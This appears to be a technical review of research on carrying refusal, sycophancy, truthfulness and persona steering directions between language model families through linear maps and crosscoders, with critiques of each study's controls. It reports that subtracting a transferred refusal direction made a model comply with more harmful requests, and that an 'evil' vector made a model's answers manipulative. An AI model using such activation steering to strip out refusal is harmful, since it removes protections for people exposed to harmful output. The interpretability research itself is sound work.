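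| Behavior | Prompts with the trait | Prompts without it | Similarity among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Similarity of these four to Gemma | Detection in the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | School math problems | Exam questions without math | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Scientific reasoning | Graduate science questions | Exam questions outside science | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 |
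| Factuality | Exam questions | Opinion-survey questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic version of an item | Other version of the same item | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | Toxic online comments | News articles | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Emotion | Angry messages | Joyful messages | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
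| Gender bias | Biased items | Unbiased items | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Racial bias | Biased items | Unbiased items | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Across all ten behaviors, the similarity averages 0.79 among the four families and 0.19 between them and Gemma. In a harder test, a classifier trained on the other families predicted which of the ten behaviors a prompt belonged to. Its accuracy was 83 percent in the four families and 16 percent in Gemma, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

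Much of the detection may rely on differences in genre. A probe that separates toxic comments from news articles can succeed by recognizing news articles, and one that separates exam questions from survey questions can succeed without detecting factuality. The two lowest scores are for emotion and sentiment, whose prompts come from one dataset and differ mainly in what they express.

The ten-way classifier has the same problem. Kim and Han trained it only on prompts that show a trait, to avoid shortcuts in the mismatched negative sets. But nearly every behavior's prompts come from a different benchmark, so the classifier could learn to recognize benchmarks instead of traits. Gender bias and racial bias share a benchmark, and the classifier often failed to tell them apart. In Mistral, it identified every gender-bias prompt but only 1 percent of the racial-bias prompts. In Phi, it identified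 3 percent of the gender-bias prompts and 95 percent of the racial-bias prompts. Kim and Han conclude that the two biases share a region of the space, but a classifier that mostly recognized benchmarks would also confuse them.

Results from early layers suggest the same thing. One eighth of the way through the models (layer 4 in Llama), the classifier already averaged 55 percent accuracy across all five families. Layers that early probably represent the wording and format of a prompt better than they represent any disposition.

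The perfect score for sycophancy calls for similar caution because Kim and Han recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. The probe therefore classified prompts, not the model's behavior. They do not describe how the two versions of an item differ. If the sycophantic version always contains a stock sentence stating the user's opinion, for example, the probe could get a perfect score by detecting that sentence.

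### Which layers, and why Gemma stands apart

Kim and Han also tried seven layer depths in each model and kept the one with the highest similarity between families for the same behavior. This probably makes 0.79 somewhat too high, though they report that similarity was stable across the middle layers. The selection also used every model's own trait directions, including those of the model later treated as unseen, so the claim that a new model needs no labeled data is not strictly true of this experiment.

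The 0.79 also lacks a baseline, because Kim and Han don't report the average similarity between different behaviors. They give only a two-dimensional plot, in which refusal lies near toxicity and mathematics near scientific reasoning. Since the anchors vary strongly along a few directions, even unrelated traits could have fairly similar coordinates.

Selecting layers did not help detection, however. When Kim and Han took every model's activations at five eighths of its depth, the ten-way accuracy averaged over all five families was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the selected layers, and the standard deviation between families fell from 0.27 to 0.18. With five families, that mean and standard deviation imply that none scored below about 0.38. Gemma's score therefore more than doubled from 0.16, even though only the other models' layers had changed.

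Its poor result thus depends partly on the choice of layers in the source models. The classifier identified 87 percent of Gemma's refusal prompts and 56 percent of its science prompts, but at most 7 percent for each of the other eight behaviors. It seems to have assigned most Gemma prompts to one or two categories, which would happen if all of Gemma's activations were shifted together in the shared space. The probes for single behaviors still scored 0.74 on average in Gemma, so information about the behaviors was still present.

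One possible explanation is that a few directions account for most of the variation in Gemma's activations, so cosine similarities to the anchors mostly reflect those directions. A fitted map can compensate by shrinking or stretching individual directions, but anchor coordinates cannot. This would fit with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that Gemma is an ordinary target for ridge maps. Gemma can even serve as the common space. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) maps models from other families onto a labeled feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and shows examples in which concepts chosen from that dictionary steer Llama 3.1 8B.

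### Refusal steered, sycophancy only detected

Kim and Han steered Mistral by adding the carried direction (averaged over the other four families), Mistral's native direction or one random direction. Each direction had length 1 and was added at strengths from −5 to +5. Kim and Han say they report steering for all five families, but their detailed results cover only Mistral. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Mistral refused at strengths −5 and +5, on WildJailbreak, which supplied the refusal direction, and on two other datasets.

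| Test prompts | No steering | Carried, −5 and +5 | Native, −5 and +5 | Random, −5 and +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81 | 64 and 86 | 58 and 89 | 79 and 82 |
| JailbreakBench | 33 | 22 and 65 | 10 and 54 | 40 and 47 |
| XSTest | 86 | 54 and 100 | 39 and 94 | 86 and 88 |

Kim and Han report the difference between the two extremes, which is 22, 43 and 46 percentage points for the carried direction. The native direction gives 31, 44 and 55 points, so the carried direction recovers 71, 98 and 84 percent of the native effect. The paper's summary describes the 46 points as an increase in refusal, but only 14 of them are an increase over the unsteered model. The other 32 come from the negative push, which made Mistral comply with more harmful requests than usual.

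The difference between the extreme steering strengths can also hide the effect of a random direction. On JailbreakBench, the random direction raised refusal above the unsteered level by 7 points when subtracted and by 14 when added, a difference of only 7. Adding the carried direction raised refusal by 32 points, and adding the native one raised it by 21. At a strength of +3, the increases were 15 points for the carried direction, 9 for the native one and 11 for the random one. On this test, steering in any direction could have produced a large part of the added refusal.

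Two further details weaken the evidence for added refusal. Kim and Han counted any answer that an automatic safety classifier rated safe as a refusal, so garbled answers could count, as in the refusal test of Bello and colleagues. The steering was also strong enough to do general damage, since adding or subtracting the random direction at strength 5 reduced Mistral's accuracy on school math problems from 64 percent to about 15 percent.

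Neither objection applies to subtracting the carried direction. Subtracting it produced many more unsafe answers, and a garbled answer is unlikely to count as unsafe. The random direction lowered refusal by at most 4 points at any strength on any of the three tests. These results are good evidence that the direction from the four other families specifically controls refusal in Mistral, although the evidence comes from one target model and a single random draw.

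The transferred directions for sentiment and emotion had a little less than half the effect of Mistral's own, and a random direction had much less. For gender and racial bias, the transferred directions, Mistral's own and the random ones all made Mistral choose biased answers more often when applied strongly with either sign, so nothing specific to bias transferred. The mathematics direction only made Mistral worse at math, as the random one did.

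For sycophancy and toxicity, Kim and Han show that directions from different families resemble each other and that a probe transfers, which is evidence about detecting these traits in prompts. They did not steer either trait, so their results don't show whether a sycophancy direction from Llama or Qwen would make Mistral more sycophantic. Sycophancy would also be a harder test of the method than refusal, because the anchors contain so little related to it.

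### One dictionary for two models

Jiralerspong and Bricken did steer sycophancy across families, with a tool they had built to find differences between models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads the two models' activations on the same text, $x_A$ and $x_B$, turns them into one list of feature values $f$, and rebuilds both activations from that list. Leaving out constants,

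$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac12\big(W_A x_A + W_B x_B\big)\right), \qquad \hat x_A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat x_B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

$\mathrm{TopK}$ keeps only the largest values, about 200 per token here, and sets the rest to zero. Each feature $i$ has one value but two vectors, $d_i^A$ in the first model and $d_i^B$ in the second. Training produces a long list of paired directions, which can work like a bilingual dictionary.

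Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. The two models tokenize text differently, so the researchers extended a window in each model until both windows contained the same text, then paired the activations at the final tokens. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the activation at "1989" is paired with the activation at "9". This procedure worked for 99.2 percent of 1,000 sample texts. The researchers reserved 5 percent of the features for each model alone, to capture differences between the models, and let the models share the other 90 percent.

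They then took three trait directions from Llama, for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behavior, found with an existing method for such "persona vectors" that does not involve the crosscoder. To carry a vector $v_A$ to Qwen, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the matching Qwen vectors:

$$v_B = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos\!\big(d_i^A, v_A\big).$$

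Finally, they rescaled $v_B$ to the length of $v_A$, although the two models' activations may differ in scale.

The evidence is a set of example answers. When steered with the sycophantic vector, both models agreed excessively and flattered the user. With the hallucinating vector, both invented Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama's answers dark and nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative and predatory. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the two models' sycophantic behavior strikingly similar, and take the transfer as strong evidence that the crosscoder has aligned the models' representations.

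Readable examples show that something transferred, since steering in a random direction would rarely make a model flatter its user at length. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report no scores for these transfers, no random direction and no native Qwen vector, so neither recovery nor specificity can be calculated. They transferred vectors only from Llama to Qwen. Controls matter most for hallucination, because any strong steering may cause a model to make things up. A suitable control would combine ten randomly chosen shared features in the same way. For other features in the study, Jiralerspong and Bricken had a judge model score answers to 30 prompts at many steering strengths, and the same procedure would have worked here.

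The highest similarity between any persona vector and any single crosscoder feature was 0.380, for the sycophantic vector. The highest values for the evil and hallucinating vectors were 0.354 and 0.259. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue from these low figures that the persona vectors were new to the crosscoder, so the transfer was a real test of it. The low figures also mean that the translation is approximate. The ten features chosen for sycophancy would account for about 62 percent of the vector's squared length if they were perpendicular to one another, and less if they overlap.

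The feature closest to the sycophantic vector has an automatically generated label describing first-person, emotional language with narcissistic personalities. Labels for others among the ten describe sarcasm and exaggerated claims, marketing copy, greetings from an assistant, and sentimental writing about relationships. None describes agreement with a user's beliefs, so the transferred vector may have produced an effusive style more than a tendency to endorse false claims. These two traits have separate directions, according to work cited by Chen and colleagues. A test with factual questions in which the user states a wrong answer could distinguish them.

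### What a failed transfer means in a shared space

Jiralerspong and Bricken also measured how well individual features transfer. They carried features between the models with a separately trained linear map, steered both models, and asked a judge to rate how similar the results were. The features that transferred worst included two that were clearly political, alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and American exceptionalism in Llama. Features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for the Django web framework in Qwen, also got the worst possible rating. Both models surely have the concept of hiking trails, and Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that calling a feature exclusive to one model describes how that model represents concepts, not which concepts it has.

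Some of the failures may come from their map, which they applied with its constant term, as Bello and colleagues did. In two of their five published examples, Llama features for floating islands and for legal language led Qwen to repeat "the user is the user". The constant term is the same for every feature, so it could cause this repetition, although Qwen may break down this way under any strong steering.

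In *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), as in Kim and Han's work, Gemma looked like an outlier under one method, and here a change of method removed most of the gap. The study trained one dictionary on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. A standard crosscoder explained 68 to 69 percent of the variance in the other three models' activations, but 23 percent for Gemma 3. SharedSAE scales each model's activations before selecting features jointly across models, so that the model with the largest activations does not dominate the selection. It also trains with features selected from each model alone. With features selected from Gemma alone, the dictionary explained 82 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations.

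Ognev and colleagues also compared what a shared feature responds to with what steering with it produces. An automatic pipeline described each feature and scored how well the description fit in each model. Scores for whether the feature responds to the described content correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for whether steering with it produces that content correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the team chose the descriptions. Steering scores were also low within single models, including for autoencoders trained on one model alone, so part of the weak correlation is probably measurement noise. In a direct test, steering with the same feature moved all four models toward the same concept, but features that detect particular tokens never steered any of them.

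## A test on 110 pairs of models: transfer depends on the map's training data

Several of the failures described so far could come from the map between the models rather than the models themselves. Syed fitted maps on 115 prompts, and Kim and Han's anchors included nothing about sycophancy. To test this possibility, Armstrong and colleagues kept the models and directions fixed, changed the texts used to fit the map, and measured how much of each direction's effect transferred.

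### Eleven models and three tools

The 11 instruction-tuned models come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. Pairing each with every other, in both directions, gives 110 pairs. Armstrong and colleagues took the residual-stream vector at a prompt's last token, usually halfway through the model for refusal and three quarters of the way through for the other tools. They scaled each vector to length 1, which removes the differences in activation size that can distort a ridge penalty.

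They carried three tools from model to model:

- **A refusal direction**, the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it to the target while it answered 64 other harmless requests, and counted the answers that contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".
- **A correctness direction**, built from 50 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, they subtracted the average activation on the wrong answers from the activation on the right one. On a new question, the prediction is the option whose activation lies furthest along the direction. The tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
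- **A sentiment probe**, the difference between mean activations on 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, which classifies new reviews.

Only the refusal direction changes what a model writes. The other two read the model's activations and leave its behavior alone.

Armstrong and colleagues steered each target at the lowest of five strengths at which the target's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless requests. Mistral 7B refused only 9 percent of harmful requests without steering, so for refusal they used it only as a source, which left 100 pairs. They ran the main experiments five times, each time redrawing the control directions and the prompts used for the trait directions and the map. They computed 95 percent intervals by resampling models rather than pairs, because pairs share models. This made the intervals two to three times wider.

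### What changing the texts does

The standard map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine sources, including school mathematics, law and programming. The other maps added or substituted "task prompts", which are closer to the texts each tool operates on. These were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, the answer options of 200 questions per test for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. The task prompts were unlabeled and didn't overlap with the prompts that define or test the tools. The table gives recovery in percent for refusal and correctness, and plain accuracy for sentiment, where the targets' own probes average 89.5 percent.

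| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| *Control:* random source direction, mapped | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
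| *Control:* random direction in the target | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

The large negative numbers for ARC come from the recovery formula. Picking answers with a random direction scores at about chance level, well below what the models achieve by choosing the most probable answer. Dividing that loss by the modest gain from the native direction gives about −150 percent.

For refusal, the interval around 54 percent is 37 to 70, and the interval around 102 percent is 99 to 106. Adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, instead of the full set of 512 task prompts, also gave 102 percent. Of the 500 runs, 97 percent recovered at least 80 percent, and the weakest recovered 44 percent. Most of the weak runs had the 1B Llama as target. Its own direction raises refusal by only about 50 points, so small differences change the ratio a lot.

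A recovery above 100 percent does not mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Armstrong and colleagues also compared refusal over the whole range of strengths for one seed. The map fitted with task prompts recovered 95 percent, and the map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 67 percent.

In one example, they steered the 70B Llama with a refusal direction from the 7B Qwen and asked it to name three jobs related to computer programming. The model listed three jobs as usual when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. When the map's training data included task prompts, it replied that it couldn't help with that information, as it did when steered with its own refusal direction.

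The ARC result shows that training the map on texts about the same subject is not enough. The ordinary questions used to train it already included 600 from ARC, but the map recovered only 16 percent of the gain. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the ordinary data contained only questions.

### How much the source model contributes

The 102 percent figure is weaker evidence of a shared refusal mechanism than it seems. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts encodes where the target's activations for each kind lie. If the source's activations separate the two kinds at all, the map will send the source's difference between them close to the target's. Huang and colleagues' maps have a similar problem, although here the map and the direction come from different prompts, so the arithmetic does not guarantee the result.

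Armstrong and colleagues' comparison supports this reading. They built a refusal direction in the target model from the same 16 prompts of each kind, without a source model, and it recovered 97 percent, against 103 percent for the transferred direction in the same runs. The first principal component of the target's activations on those prompts recovered 92 percent after they used the prompt categories to choose its sign. They conclude that transferring a refusal direction saves no labeling but does show that the mechanism corresponds across models. The second claim goes a little too far for maps trained partly on task prompts, because a source model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones but never refuses might do equally well.

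The controls do not settle this, because the random source directions went only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. In the target model, the task prompts vary most along an axis that is nearly the refusal direction. A map fitted mainly on such prompts could therefore send many inputs partly toward refusal, the risk that Bosco and Srinivasan point out. Sending random directions through the map fitted with task prompts would have tested for this.

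The 54 percent is better evidence that the models have something in common, because that map was trained on ordinary questions, not harmful instructions. The correspondence it learned from those questions must therefore extend to the refusal direction. Random directions put through the same map had no effect.

For correctness and sentiment, the source clearly contributes information that the target's unlabeled activations do not supply. On ARC, the first principal component of the target's activations on 200 questions did worse than no direction (−14 percent), while the carried direction recovered 88 percent. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the carried ARC direction is worth about 25 labeled questions in the target. A sentiment probe carried through a map with 10 unlabeled reviews was 9 points more accurate than a probe built from 10 labeled ones. Armstrong and colleagues never used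 either tool for steering, although these two have the strongest evidence of a contribution from the source.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern with a short calculation about ridge regression. Suppose that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, up to noise:

$$h_B = A\,h_A + b + \text{noise}.$$

$A$ is the true correspondence, which the experimenter has to estimate. If $v$ is the direction in the source, the native direction in the target is then $Av$, apart from noise. The map's estimate of it comes about in three steps:

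1. Split $v$ into components along the principal axes of the source's activations on the map's texts.
2. Multiply each component by $s/(s+\lambda)$, the share that ridge regression keeps along an axis with spread $s$. Call the shrunken vector $Sv$.
3. Apply the true correspondence to what is left. The carried direction is $ASv$, again apart from noise.

The error is therefore $A$ applied to the part of $v$ that the second step removed. Their Proposition 1 states this as

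$$\mathbb{E}[Mv] - \mathbb{E}[v'] = -\lambda\,A\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

where $M$ is the fitted map, $v'$ the native direction and $X$ the centered source activations on the map's texts. The coverage score measures how much of the direction's length survives the shrinking:

$$c = \frac{\lVert Sv\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

It lies between 0 and 1. Computing it requires no labels from the target, and apart from the choice of $\lambda$, it depends only on the source model.

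For an example, take a source with two axes, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ and the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Let the target's axes coincide with the source's, so that the true answer is also (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the map's texts vary a lot along the first axis, with a spread of 99, and hardly at all along the second, with a spread of 0.25. The shares are

$$\frac{99}{99+1} = 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.25}{0.25+1} = 0.2,$$

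so the carried vector is $(0.8 \times 0.99,\ 0.6 \times 0.2) = (0.792, 0.12)$. Its length, and hence the coverage, is 0.80. It points about 28 degrees away from the true direction, because the map has nearly erased the second component. If the texts had a spread of 99 along both axes, the carried vector would be (0.792, 0.594), with a coverage of 0.99 and an angle of zero.

The example also shows why 32 prompts can be enough. If the spreads are again 99 and 0.25, we can add 16 prompts that lie 0.5 to one side of the average along the second axis and 16 that lie 0.5 to the other side. Each prompt adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the spread along that axis, which rises to 8.25. The share kept along the axis goes from 0.2 to 0.89, and the angle falls from 28 degrees to about 3. For the refusal direction, harmful and harmless instructions serve as the two groups of prompts, because the difference between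 them defines the direction.

Low coverage does not always mean a wrong direction. With a spread of 0.25 along both axes, the carried vector would be (0.16, 0.12), with a coverage of only 0.2, yet it would point exactly the right way, and rescaling would restore its length. The proposition therefore gives an upper limit on the angle $\theta$ between the carried and native directions, not its value:

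$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert Av\rVert}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 when the true correspondence stretches no direction more than $v$, and larger otherwise. In the example, $\kappa$ is 1, and a coverage of 0.80 allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. For refusal, coverage averaged 0.88 with the map fitted on ordinary questions. This limits the angle to 28 degrees if $\kappa$ is 1, and sets no limit once $\kappa$ exceeds about 2.1. With all the task prompts, coverage averaged 0.995, and the limit is about 6 degrees if $\kappa$ is 1.

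### How well coverage predicts recovery

Across the 3,500 refusal runs, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.67 with recovery. The correlation was similar for ARC (0.71) and TruthfulQA (0.68) and weaker for sentiment (0.45). The relation for refusal looks like a threshold, since runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

This evidence is less broad than it looks, because the 3,500 runs consist of seven maps for each pair and seed, and coverage varies mostly between the maps. Average coverage was 0.46 for the school-mathematics map, 0.88 for ordinary questions, 0.96 when prompts came from other datasets and 0.97 with 32 task prompts. Among pairs that all used ordinary questions, coverage had almost no relation to recovery (a rank correlation of −0.05). An experimenter can therefore use coverage to judge whether the map's texts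 suffice, but not to choose a source model.

The threshold also differs between tools. With ordinary questions, TruthfulQA had coverage of 0.64 and recovery of 77 percent, while refusal had higher coverage but lower recovery. Another score, how well the map predicts the target's activations on the prompts that define the tool, was about as good a predictor as coverage.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a different measure for choosing a source, which also requires no labels. They replaced the target's activation on ordinary prompts with the activation mapped from the source, and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed the predictions least raised average refusal recovery from 54 to 67 percent. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80 percent.

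### Why maps fail across domains

In an earlier experiment on 20 pairs of models, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026, *Thinking in Different Spaces*) found that maps fitted on TruthfulQA questions failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and vice versa. They measured fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when a map predicts the target's activations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the domain's average activation. Within the domain used for fitting, $R^2$ was about 0.5 for TruthfulQA and 0.4 for GSM8K. Across domains, it fell to −3.83 for maps taken from TruthfulQA to GSM8K and to −1.73 in the other direction. They concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the models' activation space.

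The later study repeated the test with nine domains and 110 pairs of models. A map fitted on one domain had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, almost as good as the nine specialized maps. A map fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth, with an $R^2$ of −0.62. Armstrong and colleagues infer that the maps fail to extrapolate beyond their training data and that the models do not disagree about any of the domains.

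The two explanations are compatible. If mathematical and verbal texts vary along perpendicular directions, a map fitted on one kind of text does not cover the other's directions, but a single linear map fitted on both can handle both. The later study rules out only the stronger conclusion that no single linear map would serve both domains.

Negative $R^2$ values also make the maps look worse for steering than they are. As a control, Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps after shuffling which target activation belonged to which prompt. Such a map can predict little more than an overall average, and its $R^2$ was −1.44. Large negative values may therefore mostly reflect the distance between the average activations of different domains. This distance affects how well a map predicts activations but has no effect when the map transfers a direction.

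The same caution applies to rotations. *Thinking in Different Spaces* reported an $R^2$ of −0.56 on TruthfulQA for maps restricted to rotations, compared with 0.34 for ridge maps, and took this as evidence that rotations cannot align models of different families. But Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred with rotations worked about as well as those transferred with ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases. A rotation cannot shrink the parts of an activation that it predicts badly, so $R^2$ penalizes it for length, which does not affect how well a probe works.

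Poor coverage could explain several earlier failures, though nobody has computed the coverage score for them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues used little Greek text to train the map that lost Greek, and Syed fitted each map on few prompts. Kim and Han's choice of anchors limits their method in a similar way.

Poor coverage in the map's training data would not explain why random directions did as well as carried ones in Syed's experiment. A poorly covered direction should have little effect, as with the school-mathematics map here.

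### Family and size

Model size and family made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred once the map's data included task prompts. Recovery was 102 percent both within and across families. The direction from the 1B Llama recovered 101 percent in the 70B Llama, and the reverse transfer recovered 96 percent. The two smallest targets recovered 97 and 102 percent, without the drop that Agarwal reported below about 1.7 billion parameters.

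Transfer between the 1B and 70B Llamas is an easier test than their difference in size suggests, because they belong to the same family and Meta distilled the smaller one from larger Llama models. The average across families is better evidence that size and family matter little for refusal. But a refusal direction built in the target model from the same prompts does almost as well, so we would also expect equal recovery across all pairs if the source model contributed little.

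The differences between models are easier to see when the map is fitted only on ordinary questions. Average recovery of refusal ranged from 12 percent with the 7B Qwen as the target to 81 percent with the 2B Gemma, even though Gemma was the outlier in Kim and Han's coordinates. The source model mattered less, with averages from 28 percent for the 1.5B Qwen to 69 percent for the 70B Llama. Recovery was 58 percent within families and 53 percent across them, but only 18 of the 110 pairs are within a family, and the interval for those runs from 30 to 88 percent, so a moderate family advantage could easily go undetected.

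Size did matter for the ARC correctness direction, even with task prompts. Larger sources transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between recovery and the ratio of source size to target size. Recovery from the 1B Llama and the 1.5B Qwen ranged from −25 to 89 percent depending on the target, while every source from 2.6 billion parameters up reached at least 86 percent. Small models are useful sources only for traits that they represent well, which likely explains the low recoveries. In these two models, the native direction did not improve on choosing the most probable answer by the five points that Armstrong and colleagues required.

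Armstrong and colleagues also transferred the two reading tools between instruction-tuned models and four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the map's training data included task prompts, average recovery was 93 to 101 percent for TruthfulQA and sentiment and 61 to 92 percent for ARC. They left out refusal because base models do not refuse reliably. That is a good reason not to use base models as targets, but testing them as sources would have helped show whether a model has to refuse anything itself to supply a working refusal direction.

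### From refusal to broader dispositions

The refusal direction is a narrow kind of trait direction. It separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so it may represent a property of the request more than a preference of the model. Adding it makes the model refuse to name programming jobs, which a general concern for safety would not require.

Refusal may also be unusually easy to steer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examined eleven categories of refusal and related behavior, including safety refusals, requests the model cannot fulfil and refusals of harmless requests. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, not whether it did. If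 many directions produce refusal, a direction carried over from another model can reach full recovery without closely matching the target model's own. Counting stock phrases, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would not show whether the two directions match.

Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment across families, and their results partly agree with the coverage account. With maps fitted only on neutral text, transferred truthfulness directions reached on average 58 percent of the native effect, and sentiment directions reached 75 percent. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness texts (average $R^2$ of 0.18) than on the sentiment texts (0.32). Transferred versions of the direction that makes a model say it does not know reached 30 to 79 percent of the native gain in abstentions on questions where the model's wrong answers were unstable.

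The maps into Gemma, however, had the highest $R^2$ on the truthfulness texts but gave the two weakest truthfulness steering results, at 44 and 53 percent. The missing experiment is to add unlabeled truthfulness texts to the map's training data and see whether steering rises to the native level, as it did for refusal. Without that experiment, the remaining shortfall could come from the map or from a real difference between the models.

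Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment results also show that a carried direction can steer a model without being close in angle to the model's native direction. Two directions carried into Gemma produced 70 and 72 percent of the effect of Gemma's own sentiment direction, although their cosine similarity with it was about zero or slightly below. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's own direction lies along axes unrelated to sentiment, which the carried directions avoid. Proposition 1 limits the angle between a carried direction and the native one, but the native direction is an imperfect estimate of what controls the behavior.

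Training data that covers the trait would be harder to assemble for sycophancy or malice than for refusal. Lists of harmful requests are easy to find, and the harm is visible in the prompt. A trait such as sycophancy appears in how a model answers, so the training data would need examples of models flattering their users and of models contradicting them. Choosing those examples requires a definition of the trait, and definitions differ between studies.

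All 11 models have openly available weights, which the method needs because it reads and edits activations. Eight of them have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and Armstrong and colleagues ran the two largest at reduced numerical precision. Vitenko transferred a direction to a 235-billion-parameter model, but only within one family and for a reasoning habit. Nobody in these studies has transferred a direction for a lasting disposition, such as sycophancy, between families at the 70-billion-parameter scale with controls.

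## Whether models converge on the same representations

A linear map can carry a direction between models only if their states already correspond, at least in the region that the map's training texts cover. One proposed explanation for this correspondence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huang and colleagues invoke in their paper's title. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, text and images are shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should come to represent it in the same way.

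To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model treats as similar, which requires no map. For each of $n$ inputs, they find the $k$ nearest neighbors in models A and B and compute the share of neighbors that appear in both lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

If the three nearest neighbors of "dog" are "puppy", "cat" and "wolf" in one model and "puppy", "cat" and "horse" in the other, two of the three neighbors match, so "dog" contributes 2/3 to the score. Rotating a model's states does not change the score.

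Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models. The highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the gap between that and 1 is noise or a real difference.

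They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so general training leaves less room to differ.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to find it.
- **Simplicity.** Networks tend toward simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized case for networks that learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. The best such network represents observations as vectors, and the dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one image and one description, these frequencies are the same for images as for descriptions, so both networks learn the same dot products.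 Two sets of vectors with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The proof does not cover networks trained to predict the next word, and it fails when an observation loses information. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture.

### How much a similarity score shows

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes account of all pairs of inputs and not only nearest neighbors. If $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' centered activations, with one row per problem, then

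$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The value is 1 when the activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained models scored 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement comes from the shared transformer design and that training drives models apart. Random layers probably pass on much of the structure of their input, so two untrained models can both represent texts with the same words as similar, and a high score is therefore not evidence of learning. But comparing trained models with untrained ones does not test the convergence hypothesis, which predicts that trained models become more alike as they grow.

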